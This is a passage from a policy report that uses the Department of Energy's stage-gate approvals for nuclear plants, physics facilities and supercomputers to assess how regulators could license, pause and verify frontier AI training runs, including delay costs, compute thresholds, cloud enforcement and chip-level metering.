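| June 2012 | 4.2–6.5 | Deputy Secretary approves the range and defers much of the scope |
| March 2018 | 6.5 | DOE approves the baseline, with completion in December 2025 |
| December 2024 | 10.35 | DOE approves a new baseline, with completion in January 2032 |

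The early part of this history reflects better on the gates than the numbers do. The Army Corps of Engineers made its own estimate, which cast doubt on NNSA's 2010 figure, and NNSA responded by leaving the work of three of the four old buildings where it was. In August 2012, two months after the Deputy Secretary had approved the new plan, NNSA found that the equipment would not fit inside the building. The contractor had not coordinated its subcontractors' designs, and raising the roof would have cost an estimated $540 million. In 2014, NNSA replaced the planned single large building with several smaller ones. All this was embarrassing and expensive, but NNSA had not started building the main building, and finding the error after CD-3 would have been much worse.

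DOE approved the 2018 baseline at 85 percent confidence, and the contractor completed the site preparation and an electrical substation for less than their estimated cost. But the main buildings then had problems, and the system for tracking them failed to show how serious those problems were.

That system, called earned value management, compares the budgeted value of completed work with what the work actually cost. At Y-12, the contractor put activities such as testing into shared accounts and scheduled them as tasks with no budget of their own, so reviewers couldn't track them to completion. By April 2021, with more than four years to go, the contractor had also spent $367 million of its $412 million reserve for unexpected problems, which made the gap between planned and actual costs look smaller than it was. DOE's central project office found that NNSA's own managers at the site had encouraged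 the use of other tools. The central office had certified the contractor's system in 2018, but under the 2026 Order, contractors certify their own systems.

The contractor reported the expected overrun in July 2022, three months after DOE had sent its annual budget to Congress. NNSA had to take about $200 million from other programmes. Work continued for the 29 months between the contractor's report and December 2024, when the Deputy Secretary approved the new baseline. Little of the increase came directly from the pandemic. NNSA attributed $34 million, less than 1 percent of the total, to control measures and absences.

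The cost estimates for the new baseline probably span much too narrow a range, given how far off the previous baseline was. NNSA proposed $10.3 billion, which it thought it had a 50 percent chance of meeting. The central office's review estimated that a 95 percent chance would require $10.5 billion, and the Deputy Secretary chose a figure in between, at 70 percent. According to these estimates, raising the odds from 50 to 95 percent adds only $0.2 billion. DOE was supposed to have an 85 percent chance of meeting the previous baseline, which was wrong by $3.85 billion.

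DOE could hardly have cancelled the facility in 2024, though officials could argue about its date and price. The weapons programme and the Navy need the uranium, and the only other place to process it is Building 9212. The contractor estimates that keeping that old building running from 2026 to 2035 will cost about $463 million.

### The Long-Baseline Neutrino Facility

Neutrinos are particles that pass through ordinary matter almost without effect. The Long-Baseline Neutrino Facility will send a beam of them from Fermilab, near Chicago, through 800 miles of rock to detectors in a former gold mine in South Dakota. Physicists hope the experiment will show why the universe contains more matter than antimatter.

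DOE approved the need for the project in January 2010. By early 2012, the plan's estimated cost was around $1.5 billion, and the head of the Office of Science told Fermilab that the office couldn't afford it. Fermilab then proposed a smaller detector on the surface instead of deep underground. DOE approved that version at CD-1 in December 2012, for $867 million.

This was a real refusal of an overly expensive project at an early stage, and it cost very little. But the cheaper design was too weak scientifically, because cosmic rays would interfere with a detector on the surface. In 2014, an advisory panel of physicists recommended a larger, international project with its detectors underground. DOE approved a revised CD-1 in November 2015, with a cost range of $1.26 billion to $1.86 billion.

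The new range was far too low. In February 2023, DOE approved a second revision, with a range of about $3.2 billion to $3.7 billion. The top of the range had nearly doubled. The programme office has to reconsider its choice when the increase reaches 50 percent, and it did so but kept the same choice.

By then stopping had become difficult. In 2016, DOE had given early approval, under CD-3A, for about $300 million of work at the mine. By 2023 crews were excavating the caverns and foreign partners had committed equipment, but the project as a whole still had no approved baseline.

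DOE divided the project into five subprojects: the excavation, the fitting out of the caverns, the distant detectors, the beamline and a smaller detector near Fermilab. This let the excavation get its own baseline and proceed while other designs were still immature, and crews finished it in early 2024. The split has made the work easier to manage, but it also means DOE never makes a single decision on whether the whole experiment is worth its full price. Because each subproject is of little use without the others, each approval makes the next one harder to refuse.

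### How often officials refuse

There is no good figure for how often a gate ends a project, because GAO's assessments measure overruns on approved projects and omit proposals that officials turned down. The NNSA assessment also omits projects that have not reached CD-1.

DOE once cancelled major projects often, and had terminated 31 of the 80 in GAO's 1996 review. But this was before the department had a binding order, and the end of the Cold War had removed the purpose of some of the work. The cancellations therefore show that large DOE projects can be stopped, but not that gates stop them.

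When a defence-funded NNSA construction project exceeds its original cost baseline by more than 25 percent, federal law now requires NNSA to notify Congress and then report whether it will terminate or continue the project. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), seven construction projects should have triggered these reports, but NNSA sent the notifications and root-cause assessments for only two. The requirement is similar to DOE's own deviation rule and has the same weakness, because the office that wants to continue the project has to start the process.

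Congress can also overrule a decision to stop a project, even before construction begins. In March 2023, NNSA put on hold a planned explosives plant in Texas that did not yet have a baseline, and it asked for no money for the plant the following year. Congress provided money anyway, and NNSA restarted the project in August 2024.

Another hold shows that letting overrunning projects continue can take money from other projects. In May 2025, NNSA suspended a uranium recycling project at Y-12 because overruns on other projects at the site had left a gap in its funding. The recycling project had finished its design but had no baseline. Reviewers had found nothing wrong with it at a gate, but it was easier to stop than the projects already under construction.

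Officials should ignore money already spent and compare the cost of finishing a project with the cost of the best alternative. A half-built plant can still pass that test, because finishing it may be cheaper than starting again. Finishing MOX would have cost about $30 billion more than the best alternative, but stopping it took years, mainly because it had a contractor, a host state and supporters in Congress. The alternative benefited taxpayers in general, who are much less organised.

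### The case for the gates

These statistics may understate the process's success because they count overruns only on projects that have a baseline, which leaves out weak proposals stopped at CD-1. The best example of a project stopped early may be the Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement Nuclear Facility, a plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos. NNSA deferred it in 2012, when its estimated cost reached $3.7 billion to $5.8 billion, and cancelled it in 2014, before building it. That saved far more than most projects overrun, although tight budgets had at least as much to do with the decision as any gate.

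There is also no comparison group, such as a second uranium processing facility built without gates. The early 1990s comparison in which DOE did so badly against industry and other agencies came before the Order. First-of-a-kind nuclear plants might overrun under any system, and the present one could be preventing something worse.

These arguments are reasonable, but they could be used to excuse almost any record. The statistics also leave out both the growth of the Savannah River plant, which would make the record look worse, and the proposals dropped early, which would make it look better. The cases show only that officials reshaped or dropped several projects fairly quickly when most of the money was unspent. After construction began, better oversight helped officials find problems, but they seldom refused approval as a result.

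### Where a refusal would be credible in AI

Sunk costs should be a smaller obstacle to stopping a training run than to stopping a construction project. Without its wiring, the MOX plant was a concrete shell, but a developer that stops a run keeps a working checkpoint and can use its chips for other jobs the same day. A regulator might therefore be able to refuse approval halfway through a run, though DOE would find it very hard to do so halfway through a building. The developer would still lose time to its competitors and would certainly object.

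Dependence may be the bigger problem. DOE is committed to the Uranium Processing Facility because the facility's customers have no other supplier. A new AI model has no customers during training. But once the developer's staff use it for most of their work, or hospitals and government agencies have built systems on it, refusing approval would affect people who had no part in the original decision. They would complain to the politicians who oversee the regulator. This suggests putting the most demanding gate before internal deployment and requiring the developer to justify each later expansion of the model's use.

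Having an alternative ready also helps. DOE's case against MOX became much stronger when it could point to a cheaper way to dispose of the plutonium. An AI regulator could require each developer to state, before training starts, what it will do if the new model fails a gate, such as keeping its previous model in service and moving the chips to other work. The regulator could then refuse approval without having to work out what should happen next.

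DOE's record provides little more evidence about how gates would work for AI training runs, because its projects ran into trouble over money and their supporters could always say that a bit more would fix it. A developer whose model had failed a safety test would have to make a different argument, and officials might find it easier to refuse approval.

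## Whether gates can keep up with computing hardware

DOE buys supercomputers under the same Order it follows to build laboratories and uranium plants, so these purchases are the most direct test of whether gates can work for hardware that ages quickly. DOE plans to use each supercomputer for about five years. If one arrives two years late, newer machines may already do the same work for much less.

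In the Department of Energy's *Management Model for Delivering High Performance and Leadership Class Computing Systems* (2006), the Office of Science called time a "key driver" of supercomputer projects and aimed to install each machine before advances in the industry made it obsolete.

### A shorter sequence for supercomputers

The office set out its usual way of tailoring the Order in the Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research High Performance Computing and Networking Facilities Management Plan* (2012). A supercomputer needs four approvals instead of five:

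1. CD-0: DOE approves the need. One statement of need can cover machines at two laboratories.
2. CD-1/3A: DOE approves the chosen solution, the preparation of the site and the request for bids.
3. CD-2/3B: DOE fixes the baseline and approves the contract, including the tests that the machine must pass.
4. CD-4: the machine has passed its tests.

Merging the baseline with the contract makes sense because DOE doesn't know what a new supercomputer will cost until companies bid to build it, and a contract price is much firmer than an engineer's estimate. As on other projects, DOE then has no further gate until the machine is finished, which can take four years.

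### The Exascale Computing Project and Frontier

The Exascale Computing Project prepared scientific software for machines that can do 10^18 operations a second (one exaflop) and paid six hardware companies to develop technology for them. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2021 Congressional Budget Justification* (2020), DOE formally approved the need for the project (CD-0) on 28 July 2016 and approved a combined CD-1/3A five months later, on 3 January 2017. The gap was short partly because the team had finished the conceptual design in March 2016, before CD-0.

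The next approval, a combined CD-2/3 that DOE scheduled for early 2020, took another three years. Work continued in the meantime because CD-3A had already released money for research on software and hardware. By September 2019, the Office of Science had committed about $749 million, or 56 percent of its expected share of the project's cost. DOE kept the project moving by committing more than half of that share before it finalized the plan.

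The project still went well, at least according to its director. In *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, Diachin (2024) reported that the project passed its completion review on 17 April 2024, within a total budget of $1.81 billion. DOE had required six of 11 selected applications to perform at least 50 times better than they had at the start, and nine did. Because this target was a ratio, DOE didn't have to decide years in advance which chips the applications would run on.

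Managers made 366 formal changes to the details of the plan between CD-2/3 and February 2024, or nearly two a week, with a net value of $107 million. The two most expensive were three-month extensions, which together cost $58 million and were needed because the teams got access to the new machines late. A training run would need a similar system for making changes, so that a developer could replace a faulty batch of data or adjust a training setting without reopening the gate. That system should not allow changes to the limits on compute and dangerous capabilities.

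After an application met its target, its team, outside experts and project staff took between four and 13 weeks to document and verify the result before sending it to the Federal Project Director. Thirteen weeks is more than 40 percent of a seven-month training run. Diachin also listed some drawbacks of using the Order for research: it burdened the teams heavily at the beginning, and research programmes that joined the project prioritised short-term goals over longer-term ones.

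The laboratories paid for the supercomputers from their own facility budgets, not the project's, and DOE changed the project's baseline in March 2018 to reflect this. The first machine was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Oak Ridge Today reported that planning began in early 2017 and that DOE approved going ahead late that year. In May 2019, DOE announced a contract worth more than $600 million with the manufacturer Cray (press release reproduced in Planet 3DNow!, *U.S. Department of Energy and Cray to Deliver Record-Setting Frontier Supercomputer*, 2019).

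Frontier became the first machine to pass one exaflop in May 2022. It entered full service on 5 April 2023 and passed CD-4 in the same fiscal year, according to OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs it. The whole process took about six years, nearly four of them after the contract. The gates were not the only cause of delay. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*, the project's chief technical officer recalls the vendor showing him a list of critical parts that it saw no way to get.

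Frontier took six years and was still the world's fastest supercomputer when it arrived, but it is now small by AI standards. It reached 10.2 exaflops on a benchmark that uses the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI. At that speed, a training run the estimated size of Grok 4's (5×10^26 FLOP) would take about 19 months.

DOE copes with these long timelines partly by overlapping its projects. DOE's *Upgrade Projects* describes each of the department's computing facilities as "always engaged in an upgrade project". DOE approved the need for Frontier's successor, Discovery, in May 2023, a month after Frontier entered full service. An AI regulator could likewise review the security and plans for a developer's next run while the current one continued. Each review would take just as long, but the developer would spend less time waiting.

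OLCF also found a good way to write storage requirements for a machine that didn't exist yet, by tying them to the machine's size. Users of its current machines write data equal to about 1.5 times the GPU memory each day and like to keep it for at least 60 days, so OLCF asked for storage equal to 90 times the new machine's GPU memory. An AI regulator could similarly set a compute limit as a multiple of the compute used to train the last model that evaluators had tested. That limit would stay useful longer than a fixed number of FLOP, though a long series of small increases could still lead to a dangerous model.

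### Leasing the machines

DOE's computing centres typically lease their supercomputers and own them when the lease ends. The price is fixed, the lease usually lasts no more than five years, and payments generally start only after the machine has passed its tests. The vendor therefore bears much of the cost of a late or faulty machine. The 2006 model also included a way to abandon an upgrade that failed its tests. DOE's last gate is unusually strong in this case because officials can refuse a machine before they start paying for it.

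Federal budget rules normally require an agency to record the cost of a lease-purchase up front, even if it pays over many years. The Department of Energy's *Budget Planning, Formulation, Execution, and Departmental Performance Management* (Order 130.1B, 2026) instead lets DOE pay for supercomputer leases from annual appropriations, a practice the White House budget office has approved. DOE issued Order 130.1B on the same day as Order 413.3C.

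DOE must disclose in each budget request that it intends to lease the machines, and must estimate the year's payments, including interest. It can also notify the budget office outside the annual cycle if a need arises. Before a laboratory contractor can sign a lease, the financing costs have to be allowable under its contract with DOE. But DOE doesn't have to request a separate review of how the lease affects the federal budget totals.

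Leasing gets machines to scientists sooner, because a laboratory doesn't need the full price in one year. It also weakens the earlier gates. The 2012 plan used only operating funds for supercomputers, so CD-3 had no construction money to release.

The total project cost can also exclude the machine itself. The Department of Energy's *2023 Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee Facilities Charge* (2023) lists a proposed cost of $136 million to $224 million for the project to build Doudna, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and a separate $150 million to $400 million for the machine. Under the 2026 thresholds, the head of a programme office could approve a $224 million project without an external independent review. Including the machine at the top of its range would raise the total to $624 million, which would require an Under Secretary's approval and an external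 independent review.

### The AI machines of 2025 and 2026

DOE has recently acquired AI machines by two very different routes, one of which is the Critical Decision gates, used for Doudna and Discovery. DOE approved the need for Doudna in October 2021 and announced a contract with Dell, using Nvidia chips, 43 months later, on 29 May 2025 (insideHPC, *DOE Announces ‘Doudna’ Dell-NVIDIA Supercomputer at NERSC*, 2025). The announcement gave 2026 as the delivery date, but the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the start of the project's delivery phase in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

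The Discovery supercomputer took 29 months to get from CD-0 to the choice of a supplier in October 2025. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build it with AMD chips, and insideHPC's *HPE to Build AMD-Powered Exascale and AI Supercomputers for Oak Ridge* (2025) gives 2028 as the delivery date. The gates account for only part of this time. According to heise online's *Supercomputers*, bids for the machine, which will cost about $500 million, closed just over a year before DOE named the winner. The requirements also changed. In January 2024, OLCF removed the option of upgrading Frontier, and a month later it cut the time allowed for saving a checkpoint from five minutes to one (OLCF, 2023).

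DOE announced a second Oak Ridge machine, Lux, on the same day as Discovery. AMD leads the project, with HPE and Oracle, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists large-scale AI training among its uses. FedScoop reported that the partners would build it at "record speeds" and have it ready in early 2026, only a few months later. The next day, DOE announced two machines with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. DOE expected Equinox in the first half of 2026.

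These were public-private partnerships. A DOE official said that for the Oak Ridge machines, the companies provide the equipment and capital, DOE hosts the equipment, and DOE and the companies share the computing power. DOE's 2027 budget request puts its AI supercomputing partnerships under an AI and quantum office, separate from the office that manages Doudna and Discovery.

It is unclear whether any of the partnership machines passed a Critical Decision. If a company owns the equipment, DOE may not be acquiring a capital asset, in which case the Order wouldn't apply. Either way, DOE could get an AI machine within months only by leaving out the long competition and sequence of approvals it used for Discovery. This doesn't prove that gates can't keep up with hardware, since Lux also used chips already on sale, while Discovery will use chips that AMD had yet to release. But a regulator should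 attach its gates to the training run rather than to ownership of the hardware, because a developer could avoid ownership-based gates by renting.

### How fast the hardware changes

Nvidia used to introduce a new generation of AI chips about every two years. It announced its Hopper chips in March 2022 and Blackwell in March 2024, then said it would introduce a new generation every year. A Blackwell chip can do more than twice as many operations a second as the H100, a Hopper chip, though it also costs more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that performance per dollar was improving by about 30 percent a year.

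That progress might not continue. OLCF observed in its report on 2023 that transistors no longer get cheaper with each generation, so "the easy increase in performance" is gone. Designers now have to improve performance in other ways, such as lower-precision arithmetic or faster connections between chips.

Companies can build clusters quickly. In 2024, xAI set up 100,000 H100 chips in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, according to the company. A site that needs new buildings and power lines takes longer, often more than a year.

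The chips remain useful for longer than the pace of new releases might suggest. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period over which it writes off some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its period to five and a half. The Next Platform's *The Stepping Stones In America To Exascale And Beyond* notes that supercomputing centres and cloud companies are keeping large machines in service longer. But companies set write-off periods partly by judgement, and they can still use a chip to serve customers when it is too old for frontier training.

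Training compute grows much faster than hardware improves. Epoch AI estimates that it grows fivefold a year, which means it doubles about every five months. If performance per dollar rises 40 percent a year, spending has to rise about 3.6-fold a year to account for the rest.

| Process | Approximate time |
|---|---:|
| DOE's central office reviews the need for a project of $1 billion or more | 25 days |
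| Verification of one Exascale Computing Project result | 4–13 weeks |
| xAI sets up its first 100,000 chips | 4 months |
| Exascale Computing Project, CD-0 to CD-1/3A | 5 months |
| Frontier training compute doubles | 5 months |
| A frontier training run | 7 months |
| Nvidia introduces a new generation of chips | 1 year |
| Discovery, CD-0 to choice of supplier | 29 months |
| Doudna, CD-0 to contract | 43 months |
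| Planned service life of a DOE supercomputer | 5 years |
| Frontier supercomputer, planning to full service | 6 years |

DOE's individual reviews are short enough to fit an AI developer's schedule, but the intervals between its gates are too long. DOE took 29 months to choose a supplier for Discovery. Training compute growing fivefold a year would increase almost 50-fold in that time, so a training plan approved at the start would be obsolete by the end.

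### What a delay costs

The simplest estimate spreads the price of a cluster evenly over its life:

cost of waiting = (price ÷ life in days) × days of waiting × share of the cluster left idle

For a $10 billion cluster with a five-year life, this gives:

$10 billion ÷ 1,825 days ≈ $5.5 million a day

A 90-day wait with the whole cluster idle would cost about $490 million. Most developers could probably find other work for 80 percent of the cluster, which would cut the cost to about $100 million.

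$490 million may be too low for a new cluster. Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site cost about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, so $10 billion would buy the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, they would rent for $9.6 million a day, or about $860 million over 90 days. Rent also covers electricity, interest and profit, and idle chips would use less electricity, so the true cost is probably between the two figures.

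Even $860 million is less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a leading developer could afford the idle hardware. It would worry more about what its competitors did during the 90 days.

A delay before the developer buys anything is different, because the same money buys more computing power later. If performance per dollar improves by 40 percent a year, a three-month wait gives:

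1.4^0.25 ≈ 1.09

The developer gets about 9 percent more compute for its $10 billion, and that extra compute would have cost almost $900 million at the earlier price. At Epoch AI's 30 percent, the gain is about 7 percent. The developer might still prefer not to wait, because it would lose three months of use and might lose its place in the queue for chips, but the gain offsets part of that loss. A delay after the cluster has been delivered brings no such gain, and the hardware ages in the meantime.

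Better algorithms can also make up for some of the lost time. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If a seven-month run started three months late and the developer used the wait to adopt methods that had improved at this rate, the run would need 77 percent as much compute and take about 5.4 months. The model would then be ready about 1.4 months late instead of three.

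The same improvement makes old approvals unsafe. If a regulator approved a run of 10^27 FLOP and the developer started it two years later, better algorithms could make it equivalent to a run of 8×10^27 FLOP using the methods available at approval. Approval should therefore expire within a few months, or at least require a new capability forecast if the developer starts late.

### Which gates are cheap

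The cost of a review depends mainly on what has to wait for it:

| When the regulator reviews | What has to wait | Cost in idle hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developer orders chips | The order | None |
| While the cluster is under construction | Nothing, if the review finishes first | None |
| After the cluster is ready, before training | The run | Up to $5.5 million a day |
| During training, with the run paused | The run | Up to $5.5 million a day |
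| During training, while the run continues | Nothing | None, but a refusal wastes the compute used since the checkpoint |
| After training, before anyone uses the model | The model | Little, because the chips can do other work |

(The daily figures are for the $10 billion cluster.)

A regulator should therefore review as much as possible before the cluster is ready. Reviewers can examine the security plan, the shutdown procedure and the developer's choice of tests while builders are still installing the chips. In xAI's case, that would have given them 122 days. A developer that reuses an existing cluster has no construction period, but it could submit these documents during its previous run.

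The gate just before training is potentially the most expensive, and it comes when the regulator has the least evidence about the model itself. It should be a short check that the developer has done what it promised and that nothing important has changed. The regulator should start its main review months earlier, when it could already examine the same forecasts.

Testing a checkpoint during the run may take days or weeks. If training continues, the model could become more dangerous before the results arrive, so the regulator should let the run continue only up to a compute limit set in advance. If the model is close to a hard capability limit, the regulator should require a pause despite the cost.

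Holding back a finished model wastes little money on idle chips, but it could still be very expensive, because the developer loses revenue and the model loses some of its lead over competing models every week. If a model would have been the best available for six months, a 90-day review uses up half of that period. A long review is still easiest to justify at this gate, because evaluators can finally test the model that people would use.

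### Whether losing time is the purpose

One reply to these calculations is that a safety gate is meant to cause delay. People accept that a nuclear readiness review leaves an expensive plant idle, because starting an unsafe plant could cost far more. Suppose a serious AI accident would do $100 billion of damage. A 90-day wait costing $490 million would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of that accident by more than half a percentage point. Some people would add that delay is useful even if the reviewers find nothing, because it gives safety research time to catch up.

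That is a good reason not to let the cost of idle chips decide the matter, but it doesn't justify every delay. If a review takes 90 days because the regulator has only 40 employees, most of that time produces no evidence. Hiring more staff would be far cheaper than leaving the hardware idle. $490 million would cover almost 2,000 employees for a year at $250,000 each.

The objection about competitors is harder to answer. A developer that waits 90 days gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, and frontier training compute grows by about half in that period. If those rivals face no gate, the delay might let a less careful company train the dangerous model first. The delay would then reduce risk much less than the calculation above assumes, and might even increase it.

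The argument has less force if every leading developer in a country faces the same gate, because then none of them loses ground to the others. It remains serious when competitors are foreign or evade the rules. Companies also sometimes accept short delays, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did when they chose to hold up some of their own training in 2026.

A 10-day delay is unlikely to change which developer leads, because compute growing fivefold a year increases by less than 5 percent in that time. A regulator could promise a decision within about 10 days at gates where chips sit idle until it decides, provided the developer had submitted its evidence in advance. Longer delays would then fall mainly on developers whose evidence was late or whose models had failed a test.

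## What could replace control of the budget when the money is private

Under the 2026 Order, a programme office that wants "alternative financing", such as leasing a building that a private company puts up, must still pass CD-0 and CD-1, so that officials examine the need and the alternatives. Once the Department of Energy has selected and approved the financing, the rest of the Order no longer applies, including its requirements for a performance baseline, a construction gate and a CD-4 approval. Other policies and laws govern the project instead. The Order excludes grants and energy savings contracts from the start. In an energy savings contract, a company typically pays for efficiency improvements and recovers its money from lower energy bills.

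DOE's exit is reasonable, because a private owner who overspends loses mostly its own money. An AI regulator that did the same would be left with the wrong gates, because the ones that lapse are where officials would set limits, check safeguards and approve use.

A regulator of private training runs needs another way to enforce a refusal, and few substitutes work as automatically as DOE's control of the budget.

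### A licence to train

Congress could forbid anyone to start a training run above a certain amount of compute without a licence. Several governments have written compute thresholds into rules or bills, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes the main ones. None of these three would have required permission to train:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main effect | Status |
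|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked in 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed in 2024 |

At the 40 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and one of 10^25 about $14 million. If computing performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, the smaller run will cost less than $4 million in five years. By then, a fixed threshold would apply to many start-ups and universities. Raising the threshold would exempt them, but it would also exempt more capable models, because algorithms improve too. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without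 a new law.

A compute threshold also doesn't account for much of the improvement made after pretraining. According to the same article, many post-training methods improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. A licensing law should therefore let the regulator call in a run below the threshold for review, as DOE's Under Secretaries can with cheap nuclear projects.

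The legal basis would have to be a new statute. Mark and Scher explain in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes rules of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also expect challenges under the First Amendment, which they think probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. A court might treat a licence as an "administrative prior restraint", which requires people to get official permission before they speak. A licensing scheme of this kind can survive if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

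That last condition conflicts with how DOE's gates work. A DOE official can refuse a project because its evidence is weak, and the project team then has to produce better evidence. If the burden of proof moved to the regulator, the regulator might have to show, before a model existed, that it would be dangerous. Mark and Scher note that a rule that doesn't depend on the content of speech may not need these safeguards, so a licence to use a very large computing cluster would probably be easier to defend in court than a licence for what a model may say.

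The penalty also has to be large enough to deter developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a bill now before Congress would set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. That is less than the cost of leaving a $10 billion cluster idle for five hours, so a developer that cared only about money would pay the fine and keep training. A court order to stop the run, or a ban on using the resulting model, would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

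### Three designs for licensing

Smith illustrates his three stages with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. The conditions would include secure hardware, tests at regular intervals during training and monitoring after release. He also considers requiring only a deployment licence, with conditions on how the developer trained the model. This would avoid interrupting training, but refusing the licence wouldn't help if someone had already stolen the model.

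Belfield (2024) proposes introducing requirements in stages in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Developers would first notify the government of a planned frontier run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before training, as people already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Auditors would check data-centre usage reports for undeclared runs. At a final gate before release, the regulator could demand more tests, better safeguards or further post-training. Developers that refused to take part would not be able to accumulate the newest chips.

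The design assumes that compute will keep driving AI progress. Belfield says the case for the design would be much weaker if scaling failed, algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. He also expected only five to ten companies to do frontier runs, each doing one or two a year, which would be a manageable number of applications.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute goes further in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, proposing that governments impose hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model, which is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Below these limits, Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sort systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two of these would have to be registered before training, and one strong in all three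 would need official approval of its safety and security plan.

Aguirre published those limits in 2025. The largest runs have probably passed 10^27 FLOP since then, so the limit would now forbid the leading developers' next models. He might consider that a success, because he wants to prevent superintelligence. But the limit would not be a form of staged authorisation, because a developer couldn't get permission to exceed it by presenting evidence about its own model. Belfield's design is closer to DOE's process because it requires approval before the run, independent tests throughout training and a decision before release.

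### Making data centres refuse

A developer with its own cluster could ignore a licensing law until somebody caught it. The nearest equivalent to DOE withholding payment would be a data centre that blocks unlicensed training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes such an arrangement, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check the notification before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible and says it could develop into a licensing system.

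Cloud companies already have most of the information needed to enforce a compute limit, because they bill customers by chip type and hours used. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million H100 chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation. A cloud company could warn a customer at 35 million chip-hours and stop the job at 70 million unless the customer produced a licence. It wouldn't need to look at the customer's code or data.

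A customer could evade a cloud provider's licence check by dividing the work among several providers, so the regulator would have to combine their records. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon own much of the world's AI compute and also develop models, which creates a conflict of interest. Google, for example, would be checking its own licence. Some other developers own clusters, so no cloud provider could stop them from training without a licence.

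A law should require the operator of any large cluster to refuse unlicensed training runs, whether it rents out the chips or uses them itself, and outside auditors should check its records. This duty should be in a statute because a later president can revoke an executive order. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers under an executive order that the next president revoked a year later.

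A licence combined with this duty is probably the best substitute for DOE's control of the budget available to a regulator in 2026. It uses records that companies already keep, and it puts a second company at legal risk if an unlicensed run goes ahead. It would still be weaker than control of the budget, because an operator that broke the law would have everything it needed to train.

### Chips that need permission

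Aguirre would build the control into the hardware. A regulator would issue a cryptographically signed licence for a fixed number of operations, and the chip would count them down as it worked. At zero, the chip would stop or slow down until it received another licence. The regulator could then release a run's compute in stages, and a developer that failed a gate would run out of compute, much as a DOE project that fails one runs out of money.

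*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several designs. Under one from the research organisation RAND, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1 percent of its normal performance. Another design would scatter up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each able to disable a piece of essential logic. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would use half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

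Aguirre says current chips already have the hardware for a first version. Ansari is less optimistic, because the H100's counters for tracking its operations were built for debugging, and somebody with access to the chip's internal software could interfere with them. Ansari estimates that a version secure enough to rely on would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. Even if work had started when Ansari published these figures in April 2026, that version would not be in wide use until late 2031 at the earliest.

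Experts consulted by the UN board disagreed even more. The optimists estimated that a system rival states could use to check each other would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it was impossible. Feasibility depends on who might cheat. Existing counters could be good enough for a few large American companies that also face inspections and would lose a great deal if caught tampering, but not for a foreign government with its own chip engineers.

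Metering would also create a new danger, since anyone who controlled the licensing keys could switch off a large part of the world's AI computing. Some designs would require several governments to approve a licence together, but nobody has built a prototype of one.

### Checking how developers used their compute

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: watching the sites that operators have declared, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the first two tasks remain workable even for fairly small amounts of compute, but that finding hidden sites is the first to fail as the amount gets smaller.

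At a declared site, an inspector can start with the most work the chips could have done:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

For 100,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation, this gives about 1.25×10^27 FLOP a year. The operator would then have to account for that total with a list of jobs, which would need to be nearly complete to be useful. If the list covered only 90 percent, the remaining 1.25×10^26 FLOP would be enough to hide a run above the old American reporting threshold.

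Ansari rates how ready the main methods are:

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How much compute a customer used | Usable now | Omits private clusters and other providers |
| Power readings | That a large cluster was busy | Usable now | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Software that classifies jobs | That a job was probably AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | No systematic tests against disguised jobs |
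| Inspections | Which chips are on the site | Usable now | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Near term | Doesn't show what the chip is doing |
| Replaying parts of a run | That the developer trained as declared | Needs research | No secure, efficient protocol yet |
| Tamper-resistant counters | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research | Years from wide use |

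The job-classifying software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. At that accuracy, it would misclassify 500 of every 10,000 jobs, and an inspector would have to use other evidence to sort out the errors.

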